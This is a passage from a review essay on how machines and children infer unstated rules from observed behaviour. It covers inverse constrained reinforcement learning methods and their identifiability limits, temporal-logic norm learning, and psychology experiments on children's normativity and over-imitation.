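Here J(π, c) is the total cost of policy π under c, π_E is the expert's policy, and the average is over the policies from all earlier rounds. The full formula has another term that keeps c from changing too sharply between rounds. The policy player then maximizes its reward while keeping its cost no higher than the expert's.

In the courier example, the policy player first takes the alley. The expert never does, so the constraint player penalises it. The policy player then moves to the street, matching the expert, so the constraint player has nothing left to penalise and the ring road remains allowed. But practical learning algorithms usually make the policy player act partly at random, so it sometimes takes the ring road, and the constraint player gains by penalising that too. Kim and colleagues note that this gives the constraint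 player a reason to forbid every state the expert did not visit, so the game has the same weakness as likelihood.

Kim and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant, which had either a speed limit of 0.75 or a diagonal line it must not cross. They restricted the constraint player to a linear function of the robot's speed or position, and in both cases it settled on the true limit. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the game no longer recovered the exact limit, but the learned policy still earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe. That was their main aim, and they regard recovering the exact constraint as too demanding a goal for realistic problems.

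In a harder test, the ant could walk through the walls of a maze but was penalized for doing so, and the learner had to work out where the walls were. A neural network trained on demonstrations of journeys to one goal inferred walls that did not exist. These would have blocked more than half of the ten journeys that Kim and colleagues had planned for the ant. To remedy this, they trained the network on all ten journeys at once.

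### How sure the learner should be

The methods described so far produce one best guess at the constraint. Bayesian versions instead assign a probability to each possible constraint. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, objected that earlier Bayesian methods then used only the average constraint. A user can't tell from the average how likely the true constraint is to be stricter.

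The user of their method chooses a confidence level, such as 90 per cent, and the method tries to learn a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. They explain it with a driver changing lanes, where the learner must estimate the share of people who would call the manoeuvre safe. Suppose the learner starts by treating every share as equally likely, and then eight people out of eight call the manoeuvre safe. Its average estimate is now 90 per cent, but it can be 90 per cent confident only that the share is above 77 per cent, so a cautious learner uses the lower figure. If 98 people out of 98 call it safe, the cautious figure rises to almost 98 per cent. In the actual method, a neural network supplies the equivalent of these counts by comparing a new journey with each demonstration.

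Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and two motorway-driving tasks. At 70 per cent confidence, fewer than 30 per cent of journeys should contain violations. This held for every robot except a pendulum, which was hard for all the methods. On a walking robot, higher confidence led to fewer violations and less reward. At a fixed confidence of 80 per cent, going from 100 to 300 demonstrations increased the reward, because the learner could be less strict. If the reward is still too low, the user knows to collect more demonstrations or accept more risk, whereas a user of Scobee and Sastry's threshold can't tell when to do this.

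### Choosing which demonstrations to ask for

All these learners use whatever recordings they are given. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, the learner chooses where the next demonstration starts and ends. Similarly, the newcomer could ask a student to fetch a book from the far side of the court and see whether the student crosses the grass.

The learner represents the unknown boundary with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a value at every point and how uncertain that estimate is. It draws several plausible boundaries from the model and finds the most uncertain point on each. It then picks a start and a goal so that the shortest path between them would probably press against the boundary at that point. The demonstrator makes the journey, the learner updates its model, and the process repeats.

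The learner was more accurate when it actively chose its starts and goals than when it chose them at random. For a simulated vehicle moving on a plane and avoiding three differently shaped obstacles, the active learner classified 99.56 to 100 per cent of 2,500 test points correctly, against 94.92 to 99.12 per cent for the random one. For a simulated quadcopter, the figures were 99.19 and 94.23 per cent. Most of the gain was near the edges of obstacles, where a robot looking for the shortest path is most likely to go. However, the simulated demonstrators always took paths that no small change would have improved, and the learner already knew what they were trying to minimise.

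### Keeping safe without naming the constraint

SafeQIL, the algorithm in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026), adjusts Q, the agent's estimate of future reward, without trying to identify the constraint. A second network estimates how likely a state is to have come from the demonstrations. In unfamiliar states, the agent receives a penalty instead of the task's reward, and training limits the estimated value of its actions by comparing them with a similar demonstrated state. The agent can still enter unfamiliar states, but it has an incentive to return to familiar ones.

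Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, such as driving to a goal among hazards or pushing a box. The table shows average reward before the slash and safety cost after it. Safety cost rises with violations. VICRL is a Bayesian method from 2023 that does infer constraints.

| Task | Human | No constraints | SafeQIL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 |
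| Circle inside a boundary | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 |
| Push a box | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 |

Papadopoulos and Vouros report that SafeQIL reduced safety cost by 30 to 92 per cent compared with the same kind of learner without constraints. It was also safer than Anwar and colleagues' method on all four tasks. VICRL was safer than SafeQIL on three of them, but earned much less reward on two of those three. The human demonstrators broke no constraints, and neither SafeQIL nor VICRL came close to that on most tasks. SafeQIL's reward was negative on the last two tasks, so part of its safety came from getting little done. Its results on the button task varied widely across the three training runs.

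SafeQIL treats the absence of demonstrations as a reason for caution, without determining whether anything is forbidden. That may be enough for a robot that will keep doing the same job, but it leaves no constraint for anyone to inspect, correct or give to another robot.

### Learning without unsafe data

Many of these methods have to break constraints to learn them. Anwar and colleagues' agent, for instance, learns which areas are off limits partly by entering them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a warehouse full of people. Other methods avoid this by learning from recordings, but they need recordings of agents that may have behaved unsafely. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations.

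Their learner uses the demonstrations to train a model of how the robot moves. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the expert's actions slightly, and uses the model to predict the result. If the altered version would have earned more reward, including reward after the stretch ends, the learner treats it as a probable violation and trains its constraint network to mark it as unsafe. Chou and colleagues also infer constraints from better paths the expert did not take, but their method requires a model of the robot's motion to be supplied in advance. The learner also checks whether the demonstrations look optimal under the constraint it has inferred. For example, where the expert would earn more by going further, the constraint should prevent it from doing so.

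On four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the true and predicted unsafe regions, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Their method averaged 0.707, and the best rival, which also had access to possibly unsafe recordings, averaged 0.425. But for every method they counted the highest-scoring 15 per cent of the map as unsafe, so the comparison tests whether a method puts the unsafe region in the right place, not whether it would mark far too much of the map as unsafe. Tests in which a robot planned routes through the mazes partly address this. In the widest maze, for example, the robot using their method reached the goal from about 18 of 20 starting points on average, slightly fewer than with the rival, but spent 8.5 per cent of its time violating the constraint, compared with 20 per cent with the rival.

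On five more complex simulated robots, the new method cut violations by between 34.6 and 96.8 per cent compared with the same competing method. The largest reduction was on a version of the ant, where violations fell from an average of 87.5 steps per 1,000 to 2.8 and reward fell from 1,257 to 1,130. Both methods learned from 50,000 expert steps, and the competing method also used 200,000 recorded steps of possibly unsafe behaviour.

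Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler problem, in which they gave the learner the form of the constraint and it had to estimate a single number from one demonstration. The true limit was −3, and the learner estimated −2.98 for a running robot and −2.05 for an ant. The ant estimate would forbid almost a whole unit of permitted ground. They link this larger error to the ant's demonstration, which fitted the mathematical conditions for an optimal path less well.

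## The view that behaviour fits too many sets of rules

Each of the methods just described gives an answer that comes partly from its own assumptions. Couriers who always take the quickest open route, for example, would leave the same record whether or not the ring road was banned, however many journeys they made. Those who doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a rule think such cases are normal. Their critics mostly accept that such cases exist but dispute how much they matter.

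### Rules about places nobody visits

Kim and colleagues note that there is no clear way to choose between two constraints that differ only in states the expert never enters. Suppose one college forbids students to walk on the lawn, and another forbids them to walk on the lawn or climb onto the chapel roof. If nobody in either college wants to go on the roof, a newcomer will see the same behaviour in both. The newcomer could hold the wrong belief about the roof for years without it affecting their behaviour, until they had a reason to climb up, such as to fetch a ball.

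Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore try to recover the whole set of constraints that would explain the expert's behaviour, rather than a single one. Like Chou and colleagues, they treat a move as a violation if it would have earned more than the expert's. They permit moves that would have earned less, because they want the fewest bans that explain what the expert did.

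That is a convention, and the recordings would also fit the opposite one, which forbids everything nobody did. The choice depends on which mistake is worse, climbing a forbidden roof or refusing to climb a permitted one. Equally good options are also hard to interpret, because a courier who always takes the same one of two equally quick streets may just have a habit. In their informal account, Yue and colleagues treat an equally rewarding route as forbidden if the expert never uses it, but their formal definition counts a move as a violation only if it would have earned more.

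### How many experts would settle it

Kim and colleagues give conditions under which demonstrations would identify the constraint exactly. They describe each expert by how often he or she takes each action in each state. On a 9-by-9 grid with eight moves, like the one Scobee and Sastry used, that takes 81 × 8 = 648 numbers, so each expert is a point in a space with 648 dimensions. A constraint gives each combination of state and action a cost, which may be negative, and limits the total:

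c₁ρ₁ + c₂ρ₂ + … + c₆₄₈ρ₆₄₈ ≤ 0,

where ρ₁ is how often the expert does the first thing on the list and c₁ is its cost. The boundary between permitted and forbidden behaviour is then a flat surface. Two points fix a line on a sheet of paper and three fix a plane in a room. By the same reasoning, Kim and colleagues require 648 distinct expert policies here, none of them a mixture of the others. Each expert must also press against the constraint, meaning that he or she could have earned more by breaking it. Even then, the learner finds the costs only up to scale, since doubling them all would leave the boundary where it was. Kim and colleagues call these assumptions "quite strong".

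For the result to hold, every expert's policy must also lie away from the outer edge of the space of possible behaviour. A policy that never takes some available action is on that edge, so the experts must take every available action at least occasionally. They can do this under a limit on how much people do something, such as a cap on average speed. But someone who obeys an outright ban never does the forbidden thing, so the result does not cover the kind of rule that the newcomer to the college is looking for.

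Kim and colleagues reply that the learner doesn't need to know the cost of every action in every state, because a robot will only have reason to visit some of them. They prefer to ask whether the robot will behave safely on new tasks. If its future tasks come from the same range as the demonstrated ones, then with enough demonstrated tasks it should earn nearly as much reward as the experts on average, with hardly any more violations. The number of tasks needed grows slowly with the number of candidate constraints. Going from a thousand candidates to a million at most roughly doubles that number, though halving the acceptable error quadruples it.

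Their maze experiment shows why varied tasks help. A network trained on journeys to one goal inferred walls that did not exist. Training ten separate networks, one for each journey, and combining their answers did not produce a sensible map either. One network trained on all ten journeys identified most of the real walls, because it had to find a single constraint that fit every journey.

This reply requires someone to supply the reward for every task, and its guarantee is only an average, which leaves room for a serious violation on a rare task. The guarantee also doesn't cover unfamiliar kinds of task, including those involving acts that no human could have demonstrated. And a learner can behave safely without having a correct rule to pass on, which a newcomer needs when the next arrival asks what isn't allowed.

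Another remedy is to consider fewer candidate rules. Kim and colleagues' learner found the ant's true speed limit this way, but somebody had to know already that the rule was about speed. If the rule had been about noise, the learner would still have produced a speed limit.

### A rule or a dislike

So far the learner has known what people want. A learner that doesn't know this may be unable to tell whether people avoid an action because a rule forbids it or because they dislike doing it.

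Suppose an employee prefers working from home to going to the office by 2 units of reward a day, and chooses between them by the same exponential rule as the couriers. With no limit, she would stay at home on e² / (e² + 1), or about 88 per cent, of days. Her employer allows at most 75 per cent, so she stays at home that often. A man at another firm has no limit but a weaker preference for home, of about 1.1 units. He also stays at home on 75 per cent of days, so nobody could tell from their attendance which one was under a rule.

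The numbers come from a small example with two unnamed actions that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use to illustrate a general result. When people choose with some randomness of this kind, a person under a constraint behaves exactly like an unconstrained person with a different reward:

behaviour(reward r, with the rule) = behaviour(reward r − penalty, without the rule).

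For the first employee, the penalty is about 0.9 units for each day at home. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's set-up, the learner is told the constraint and has to infer only the reward. Even the reward can't be inferred here, because any preference for home of 1.1 units or more would produce the same attendance under the 75 per cent limit.

The difference appears when circumstances change. If both firms let everyone choose freely, the woman will stay at home on 88 per cent of days and the man on 75 per cent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an inferred reward is certain to carry over to all other limits and to small changes in how actions work only if it equals the true reward plus a constant. If people could want anything, the demonstrations never narrow the reward down that far.

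*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem is worse when people always choose what is best for them. Under the limit, the first employee's best plan is to stay at home on exactly three days in four. Without a limit, she would have no reason to mix home and office like this unless she liked both equally, so a learner that assumes there are no rules has to conclude that she does. If she did, staying at home every day would be just as good, and a robot acting on that reward might do so and break the limit. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some settings every reward that explains the expert's behaviour has this defect.

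They also show that a learner can't always represent a shared rule as one shared penalty. Suppose a second employee at the same firm prefers home by 5 units a day and also stays at home on three days in four. The penalty would have to be 5 to make her indifferent, but 2 to make her colleague indifferent. A penalty of 2 for both would leave the second employee at home every day. Kim and colleagues answer that their method avoids this problem because it learns one constraint and weights it differently for each task, which here would be 2 for the first employee and 5 for the second. This works because the method is given each person's reward in advance.

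Lindner and colleagues tested the confusion in a driving simulator, where cars approached a four-way junction. Learners that inferred rewards mostly avoided crashes, which also reduced their reward, but ignored speed limits and safe distances, which conflicted with getting somewhere quickly. They broke the constraints much more often when given a new task, probably because the penalty they had learned was now the wrong size. In a simpler grid world, even a learner that was given the demonstrators' rewards and had to infer only a shared penalty behaved unsafely.

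People also make mistakes, so the learner has to work out how competent they are. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) concludes that preferring simple explanations is not enough to recover what such people want. Inferring their rules is similarly difficult. Someone who walks round the lawn when late might be obeying a rule, enjoying the walk, or bad at judging distances. A learner that must infer the person's rules, wants and competence from the same walks can usually explain those walks by adjusting any of the three.

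Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's remedy is to restrict what the learner assumes people could want. They give a condition, which a designer can check in advance, under which no difference between two possible rewards could be mistaken for the effect of the constraint. For example, if the learner assumes that couriers care only about time, it can rule out that they avoid an alley because they dislike it. If that assumption is wrong, and couriers avoid the alley because there is a dog in it, the learner will wrongly infer a ban.

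### Copying only mixtures of what others did

Lindner and colleagues' own method doesn't require knowing what anyone wants. It relies on the fact that a mixture of safe behaviours is safe. Suppose there is an unknown limit on how much noise a driver may make per trip on average. One driver averages 4 units and another averages 9, and both are within the limit. Anyone who copies the first driver on some trips and the second on the rest will average between 4 and 9, so they will also be within the limit, whatever it is.

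The method describes each demonstrator by average values of features such as speed, heading and position. It treats a new way of driving as safe if its averages are a mixture of the demonstrators' averages. Lindner and colleagues prove that the demonstrations cannot guarantee the safety of any behaviour outside this set. For any such behaviour, some combination of goals and rules would forbid it and still be consistent with every demonstrator having done the best they could.

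In the simulator, this learner always drove safely, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. With fewer, the safe set was sometimes so small that the planner found nothing in it, and the car stood still before the junction. Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to replaying old behaviour could do very badly on a new task. The experiments only partly support this. After demonstrations of left and right turns, the car could also drive straight on, and it did so much better than a learner that simply imitated the demonstrators.

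The method still requires every demonstrator to be safe and a designer to choose suitable features. If the list of features left out hooting, the method could not ensure that a learner obeyed a rule against hooting near a hospital. It also cannot distinguish what is forbidden from what people happen not to do. A newcomer to the college who followed it would keep off the grass, but would also never sing or lie down on the gravel.

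### Learning where it is too late to stop

Even a perfect set of demonstrations might teach the wrong rule. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue that inverse constraint learning finds all the states from which a violation is unavoidable, including those in which it has already happened. Control engineers call this set a backward reachable tube.

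Cyclists riding down a narrow lane towards a square where cycling is forbidden, for example, must stop before they reach it. At 6 metres per second, a bicycle that can slow by 3 metres per second every second needs 6 metres to stop, so no law-abiding cyclist will be riding towards the square at that speed from 4 metres away. A learner sees that cyclists never do this, even though it would get them across the square sooner, and concludes that it is forbidden. The rule only forbids riding in the square, but cyclists following it ride exactly as they would if getting too close to stop were also forbidden. Qadri and colleagues prove that this holds in general, and that an ideal learner would recover the larger set, which includes states where it is too late to avoid breaking the rule, even if the demonstrations covered every safe state.

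The larger set depends on the vehicle. A scooter with brakes twice as good could stop in 3 metres, so a constraint learned from bicycles would make it brake too early. A cargo bike with brakes half as good needs 12 metres. If it only checks whether its present position and speed are forbidden, it will detect no violation at 8 metres, when it can no longer stop in time. If it plans ahead, it will start braking 12 metres away to stay out of the bicycle's forbidden zone, as it would have to do anyway to stay out of the square. The bicycle's constraint therefore does not make the cargo bike too cautious, although Qadri and colleagues say that moving a constraint from a moderately agile vehicle to a clumsier one has that effect.

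Qadri and colleagues tested their argument with Kim and colleagues' algorithm and a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. One version of the car could change speed and direction about twice as sharply as the other. From about 200 demonstrated journeys, the algorithm learned a region close to the calculated backward reachable tube for each version, and the region was larger for the less agile car. Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments seemed to recover the true constraint because researchers often used agile robots, which can turn or stop so quickly that the tube is nearly the same as the true constraint.

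Qadri and colleagues propose, as future work, learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. With the bicycle, scooter and cargo bike, this would reduce the extra margin at 6 metres per second to the scooter's 3 metres. It would remove the margin only if one of the vehicles could stop almost instantly. Designers would also have to collect demonstrations from every vehicle.

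### Whether a reward is the right form for a norm

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, think that inferring rewards is the wrong way to learn norms, even if it reproduces the right behaviour. They argue that when we judge what someone did, we consider intentions, reasons, norms and what the person would have done in other circumstances. A robot in a queue should be able to explain that it is waiting for a ticket, or that this is how queues work, and a learned reward provides neither explanation. The same norm can also produce different behaviour. One person who sees somebody in pain might call a nurse, while another might hold their hand.

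Arnold and colleagues describe an agent in a shop with a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent. Buying it gains the agent 30. Stealing it gains 60, minus a penalty of 100 if the agent is caught, so stealing gains more on average whenever the chance of being caught is below 30 per cent. A learner that infers rewards from agents like this will learn to steal. But bad examples mislead machine learning in general, as they acknowledge, and a learner that looked for norms among shoplifters would do no better.

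Their alternative is to learn norms as formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for describing what happens over time. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, explain the method. A ban on walking on the grass would be

G ¬grass,

where G means "now and at every later step" and ¬ means "not". The learner measures how badly a record breaks a formula by the fewest steps it would have to delete for the rest to comply, with later steps counting slightly less. If a student spends two steps out of twenty on the grass, the cost is about 2. The learner then looks for short formulas that people break much less than an agent moving at random would. Without that comparison, it could choose a formula that is always true, which any behaviour satisfies.

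Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested reward inference on a norm that depends on the past. A care robot must help a patient from when the patient consents until the patient withdraws consent, and then must not help until the patient consents again. At most moments the patient gives no signal, so the robot has to remember the last one. They ran 500 trials, each with 30 demonstrations of 30 steps. In every trial, the robot that had inferred a reward did the wrong thing on 30 to 70 per cent of steps.

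The result counts against rewards that ignore the past, rather than rewards in general, because the robot's reward could depend only on the present situation, which did not include the last signal. A designer could add the signal to the robot's description of the situation, but Kasenberg and colleagues argue that knowing which part of the past to include is almost the same as knowing the norm. Including the whole past would be unmanageable. They accept that a system which learned what to remember, perhaps using a neural network with a memory, could infer suitable rewards, although people might find it hard to interpret.

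Kasenberg and colleagues concede that using temporal logic requires a designer to supply the basic terms, such as "consent given", though reward inference usually needs a similar list. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, notes that systems that reason with explicit norms often need people to write those norms by hand, while systems that learn by trial and error give no guarantee about what they have learned. Inferring formulas from behaviour would avoid some of this manual work and produce a rule that people can read and correct.

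But a readable rule may still be the wrong one. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave rewards out of their model and compare people with an agent that moves at random, so the method ignores temptation. A random agent would sometimes lie down on the college gravel. Students never do, so "never lie on the gravel" would score well even if nobody had ever wanted to. Kasenberg and colleagues count it as an advantage that their learner can describe the behaviour of an agent that follows no norms and only pursues rewards. For a newcomer trying to find out what is forbidden, this again confuses a rule with a dislike. Arnold and Scheutz later argued in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that a learner needs common-sense inference as well as data to understand what a norm is for.

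## The view that learners expect rules: evidence from children

If the same conduct fits many sets of rules, a learner who settles on one must be relying on something besides the conduct. One proposal is that children expect people's actions to follow rules. On this view, they learn quickly from little evidence because they already assume there is a right way to do things and only have to find out what it is.

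The lawn calculation shows how much such an expectation could affect learning. The newcomer who began with a 5 per cent belief in a rule reached only 19 per cent after seeing one person walk round dry grass. One who began at 50 per cent would reach 82 per cent after one person and 95 per cent after two. One who began at 90 per cent would be 91 per cent sure after seeing one person walk round wet grass, which is hardly evidence of a rule. A strong expectation makes learning fast where there are many rules, but where there are few, the learner will often believe in rules that don't exist.

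### A game that nobody explained

In 2008, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello taught two- and three-year-olds some made-up games and then had a puppet make a mistake. The children, especially the three-year-olds, objected. They did not object when the puppet did the same thing outside the game. But in nearly all studies of this kind, adults had introduced the activity with phrases such as "this is how daxing goes", so they had more or less told the children that there was a rule.

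Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011), in *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, left those phrases out when they tested 64 German three-year-olds. While a puppet called Max slept, each child saw an adult do something with unfamiliar objects, such as using a suction cup to push a wooden block along a board until it fell into a gutter. An experimenter then gave the child the objects, saying only "Now, you can have that." After the child's turn, Max came back and got the block into the gutter by tilting the board.

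For half the children, the adult seemed to recognise the objects and know what to do with them. For the other half, the adult seemed puzzled and appeared to make up the action on the spot. Schmidt and colleagues also varied whether the adult seemed to be teaching. Some children saw an adult who used their name and made eye contact, while others saw a stranger at a separate table who never looked at them. This tested natural pedagogy, the theory that signals such as eye contact lead children to treat what they see as general knowledge.

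Each child did four tasks, and the researchers counted the tasks in which the child clearly objected to what Max did. Objections included saying "It does not go like this!", telling Max to take the suction cup, and complaining to an adult that he hadn't used it. Children objected in an average of 2.47 tasks when the adult had seemed to know the objects, and 1.13 when the adult had seemed to be improvising. Whether the adult had addressed the child made no difference. Of the 16 children who watched a confident stranger at another table, 14 objected at least once.

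Children also copied the confident adult more faithfully, so they might have objected only because Max did something different from what they had just done. To check this, Schmidt and colleagues looked separately at the tasks in which a child had copied the action in full. Children objected in 70 per cent of these after watching the confident adult and in 42 per cent after watching the improvising one, so copying doesn't account for the whole difference. Children almost never objected in tasks where they hadn't copied the action at all, but there were only 20 of these.

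Nobody had stated a rule about the objects or disapproved of how anyone used them, so the children had only the adult's fairly expressive behaviour to go on. The confident adult raised a finger three times and hummed along with each step, while the improvising one shrugged. Three-year-olds may already have learned that people who act like the confident adult are showing them how something is done.

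The children had also practised correcting Max in a warm-up. He tried to push a ball through a hole with his nose and to draw with the wrong end of a pencil, and the experimenters encouraged the children to help. Schmidt and colleagues accept that this may have made the children more critical of him in general. It might explain why about half of those who watched the improvising adult objected at least once. But every child had the same warm-up, so it can't explain why those who watched the confident adult made more than twice as many objections.

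### A snail shell from a rubbish bag

Schmidt and colleagues explained the objections after an improvised action differently. They thought young children might be "promiscuous normativists", who assume that what adults do follows a norm unless something suggests otherwise.

Schmidt, Butler, Heinz and Tomasello tested this in a 2016 experiment, which Schmidt and Rakoczy describe in their review. Three-year-olds happened to see a stranger take junk out of a rubbish bag and do something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward with a piece of wood. The children copied the action and protested when someone else later used the junk differently. They did not treat the action as a norm if the adult had made it look like an accident.

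The result is good evidence that children expect rules, but the children also inferred a rule where there was none. They did so after one deliberate act by a stranger, without seeing several people do the same thing and with no reason to think the stranger would have preferred to do something else. A newcomer to the college who reasoned like this would believe in a rule after seeing a single person walk round the lawn, whether the grass was wet or dry. Schmidt and Rakoczy suggest that such hasty conclusions may help children pick up the enormous number of practices that people in their culture expect them to know.

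### Copying steps that do nothing

Children also copy actions that are visibly unnecessary for the goal, which psychologists call over-imitation. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten first tested this systematically in 2005, with young chimpanzees and with children aged three and four. Their box was black, with a door on one side, a bolt across the top and food in a tube behind the door (Carl Zimmer, *The New York Times*, 2005). An experimenter got the food out using both necessary and unnecessary actions, and chimpanzees and children both tended to copy all of them. When the box was transparent, so that they could see which actions did nothing, the chimpanzees left those out but the children still performed them.

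*'Over-imitation'*, by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, reviews 54 studies published between 2005 and 2018. It counts copying as over-imitation only when the learner could see that the copied action was unnecessary. Copying every step on the black box does not count, because the learner is just learning how the box works.

An unnecessary step is like a detour round a lawn, because both take effort for no obvious reason. When a person slides a bolt that isn't holding anything shut, an observer who assumes that people have reasons will look for one. The bolt might be connected to something inside the box, the person might like sliding bolts, or there might be a rule about how to open boxes. If the box has transparent walls, a child who understands what they show should be able to rule out a hidden mechanism.

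Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argue that children who copy an adult's unnecessary actions do not understand that the actions are unnecessary. They first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot such actions. For example, an experimenter tapped a plastic jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid to take out a toy dinosaur, then praised children who identified the tapping as silly. Next, the experimenter took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, mostly transparent puzzle, again adding an unnecessary step, told the child to get the turtle out "however you want", and left the room.

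The children performed the useless steps much more often than 62 others who had worked out the puzzles without a demonstration. The odds were between 5 and 147 times higher, depending on the puzzle. Among the children who saw the demonstration, those who had been best at spotting silly actions in training copied as much as the rest.

The experimenter then told the children that the study was over and gave them a prize. He pretended to be in a hurry and asked them to check whether an assistant had put the turtles back in the puzzles. Left alone with this practical task, the children still performed the useless step about as often as before on two of the three puzzles. On the third they did so less often, but still four times as often as children who had seen no demonstration. In another test, the experimenter warned 29 new children that he might do something "silly and extra" and told them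 to leave it out. They copied as much as children who had not been warned.

Lyons and colleagues conclude that when children see an adult deliberately do something to an unfamiliar object, they automatically assume the action is physically necessary. On this account, children copy useless steps because they misunderstand how the object works. If that is right, this copying, called over-imitation, has nothing to do with norms.

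One of their findings could support either explanation. The useless step on one puzzle was to turn a metal cage, and some children saw the experimenter do this with an awkwardly placed handle. Of those who copied the step, 78 per cent found an easier way to turn the cage. Lyons and colleagues reason that children who cared about efficiency would have skipped the step unless they thought it was necessary. But the children might instead have believed that a rule required them to turn the cage, without believing that it required them to hold the cage in a particular way.

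### Mistaken beliefs, friendship and norms

Other psychologists explain over-imitation socially. Over and Carpenter (2013) give a social account of imitation, and *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025) summarises one version, in which children copy because they want to belong to a group and be like the person they are watching. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) set out the norm-learning account, in which children know that the extra step has no physical effect but think it is a conventional part of a larger activity. Adults do something similar when they clink glasses before drinking.

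The explanations predict different reactions when somebody else leaves out the useless step. A child who thinks the step is physically necessary should be surprised when the box opens without it. One who copied the adult to make friends has little reason to care what a puppet does, while one who has learned a norm should object. *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* (Li, Britvan and Tomasello, 2021) cites a 2012 experiment by Kenward in which preschoolers protested when the step was left out, even though they knew it was unnecessary. Kenward, Karlsson and Persson had proposed in 2011 that children may feel they ought to follow a demonstration whose purpose they don't understand.

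Children also copy selectively. Schmidt and Rakoczy report that children leave out the useless step when the aim is to be efficient rather than to follow convention. Keupp and colleagues found less over-imitation when children acted in a different context from the demonstration. A false belief about how a box works should affect a child's behaviour wherever the box is, whereas a convention may apply only to a certain game. In an earlier study, Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) likewise concluded that their results favoured norm learning over mistaken belief or affiliation.

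Keupp and colleagues (2016) found that children copied less when copying had a downside. This shows that they can weigh the extra step against other things, but it doesn't settle why they perform it, since a child who copies for any of these reasons might skip a step that has a downside. In a more revealing comparison, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed 93 children aged four to six how to put tokens into a tube to earn stickers. Copying the sequence of actions they saw would lose the children some of the stickers. They copied it faithfully and gave up stickers when the actions looked like a ritual, but otherwise ignored the actions and earned as many stickers as possible.

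Children who ignored the extra actions evidently understood that they could get stickers without them, so those in the ritual group were probably not confused about the same tube. They were also giving up something they presumably wanted, like a student who is late for a lecture and still walks round the lawn. In another experiment, by Zhao and colleagues (2023), some children adopted a new convention of stacking materials before collecting marshmallows, but found their own way of stacking that got a better result, which in machine-learning terms is maximising reward under a constraint.

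Other results suggest that norms aren't the whole explanation. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten and colleagues (2016) found high levels of over-imitation in children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment and had no social contact with the person they copied. They think social theories can't easily explain this, and suggest that people may copy everything at first, then drop the useless parts with experience. The finding counts against affiliation more than against norm learning, because people often keep to rules when they are alone.

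Children also sometimes seem to misunderstand what an action does. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (2021) describes an earlier study in which children copied less if the demonstrator used one tool for the useless action and another for the useful one. Using the same tool for both may make the useless action look functional. As for affiliation, *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) found that children copied unkind people as much as kind ones, and preferred to copy the kind ones only once they knew more than one way to do the task.

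Hoehl and colleagues conclude that how much each cause contributes depends on the situation, so a child who slides a useless bolt hasn't necessarily learned a norm. The children who protested at omissions and those who gave up stickers for a ritual are much better evidence of norm learning.

### Whether the children had learned a prohibition

In all these experiments, an adult showed children a way of doing something, and a ban appeared only when a child objected to someone doing it differently. A child who tells Max "You must use this!" seems to have learned an obligation to use the suction cup, which implies that tilting the board instead is wrong. The obligation and the ban can have the same effect, as with the traveller who must go through either b or c.

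Unstated prohibitions are harder to learn by watching than rules about what to do. In the puppet experiment, the child saw an action, performed it, and then saw Max do something else with the same objects. A child can learn that one pushes the block without thinking of tilting the board, but a newcomer to the college has to think of crossing the grass to learn that it is forbidden.

It is also unclear how much the children thought was forbidden. Max did only one wrong thing in each task, so nobody knows whether the children would have accepted a third method or minded if he had sat on the board. If they objected to every use they hadn't seen, they would be like an unrestrained version of Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, which forbids everything missing from the demonstrations. We do know that children limit rules to a context. Schmidt and Rakoczy report that three-year-olds protest when a player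 makes a wrong move in a game, but not if the player has announced that he is doing something else.

Children do enforce real prohibitions. By the age of three, according to Schmidt and Rakoczy, they intervene when someone destroys or steals another person's property. But these acts do visible harm, and most three-year-olds have heard many times that they mustn't take other people's things. Their protests show that they understand the ban, but not that they could have learned it by watching people leave one another's things alone.

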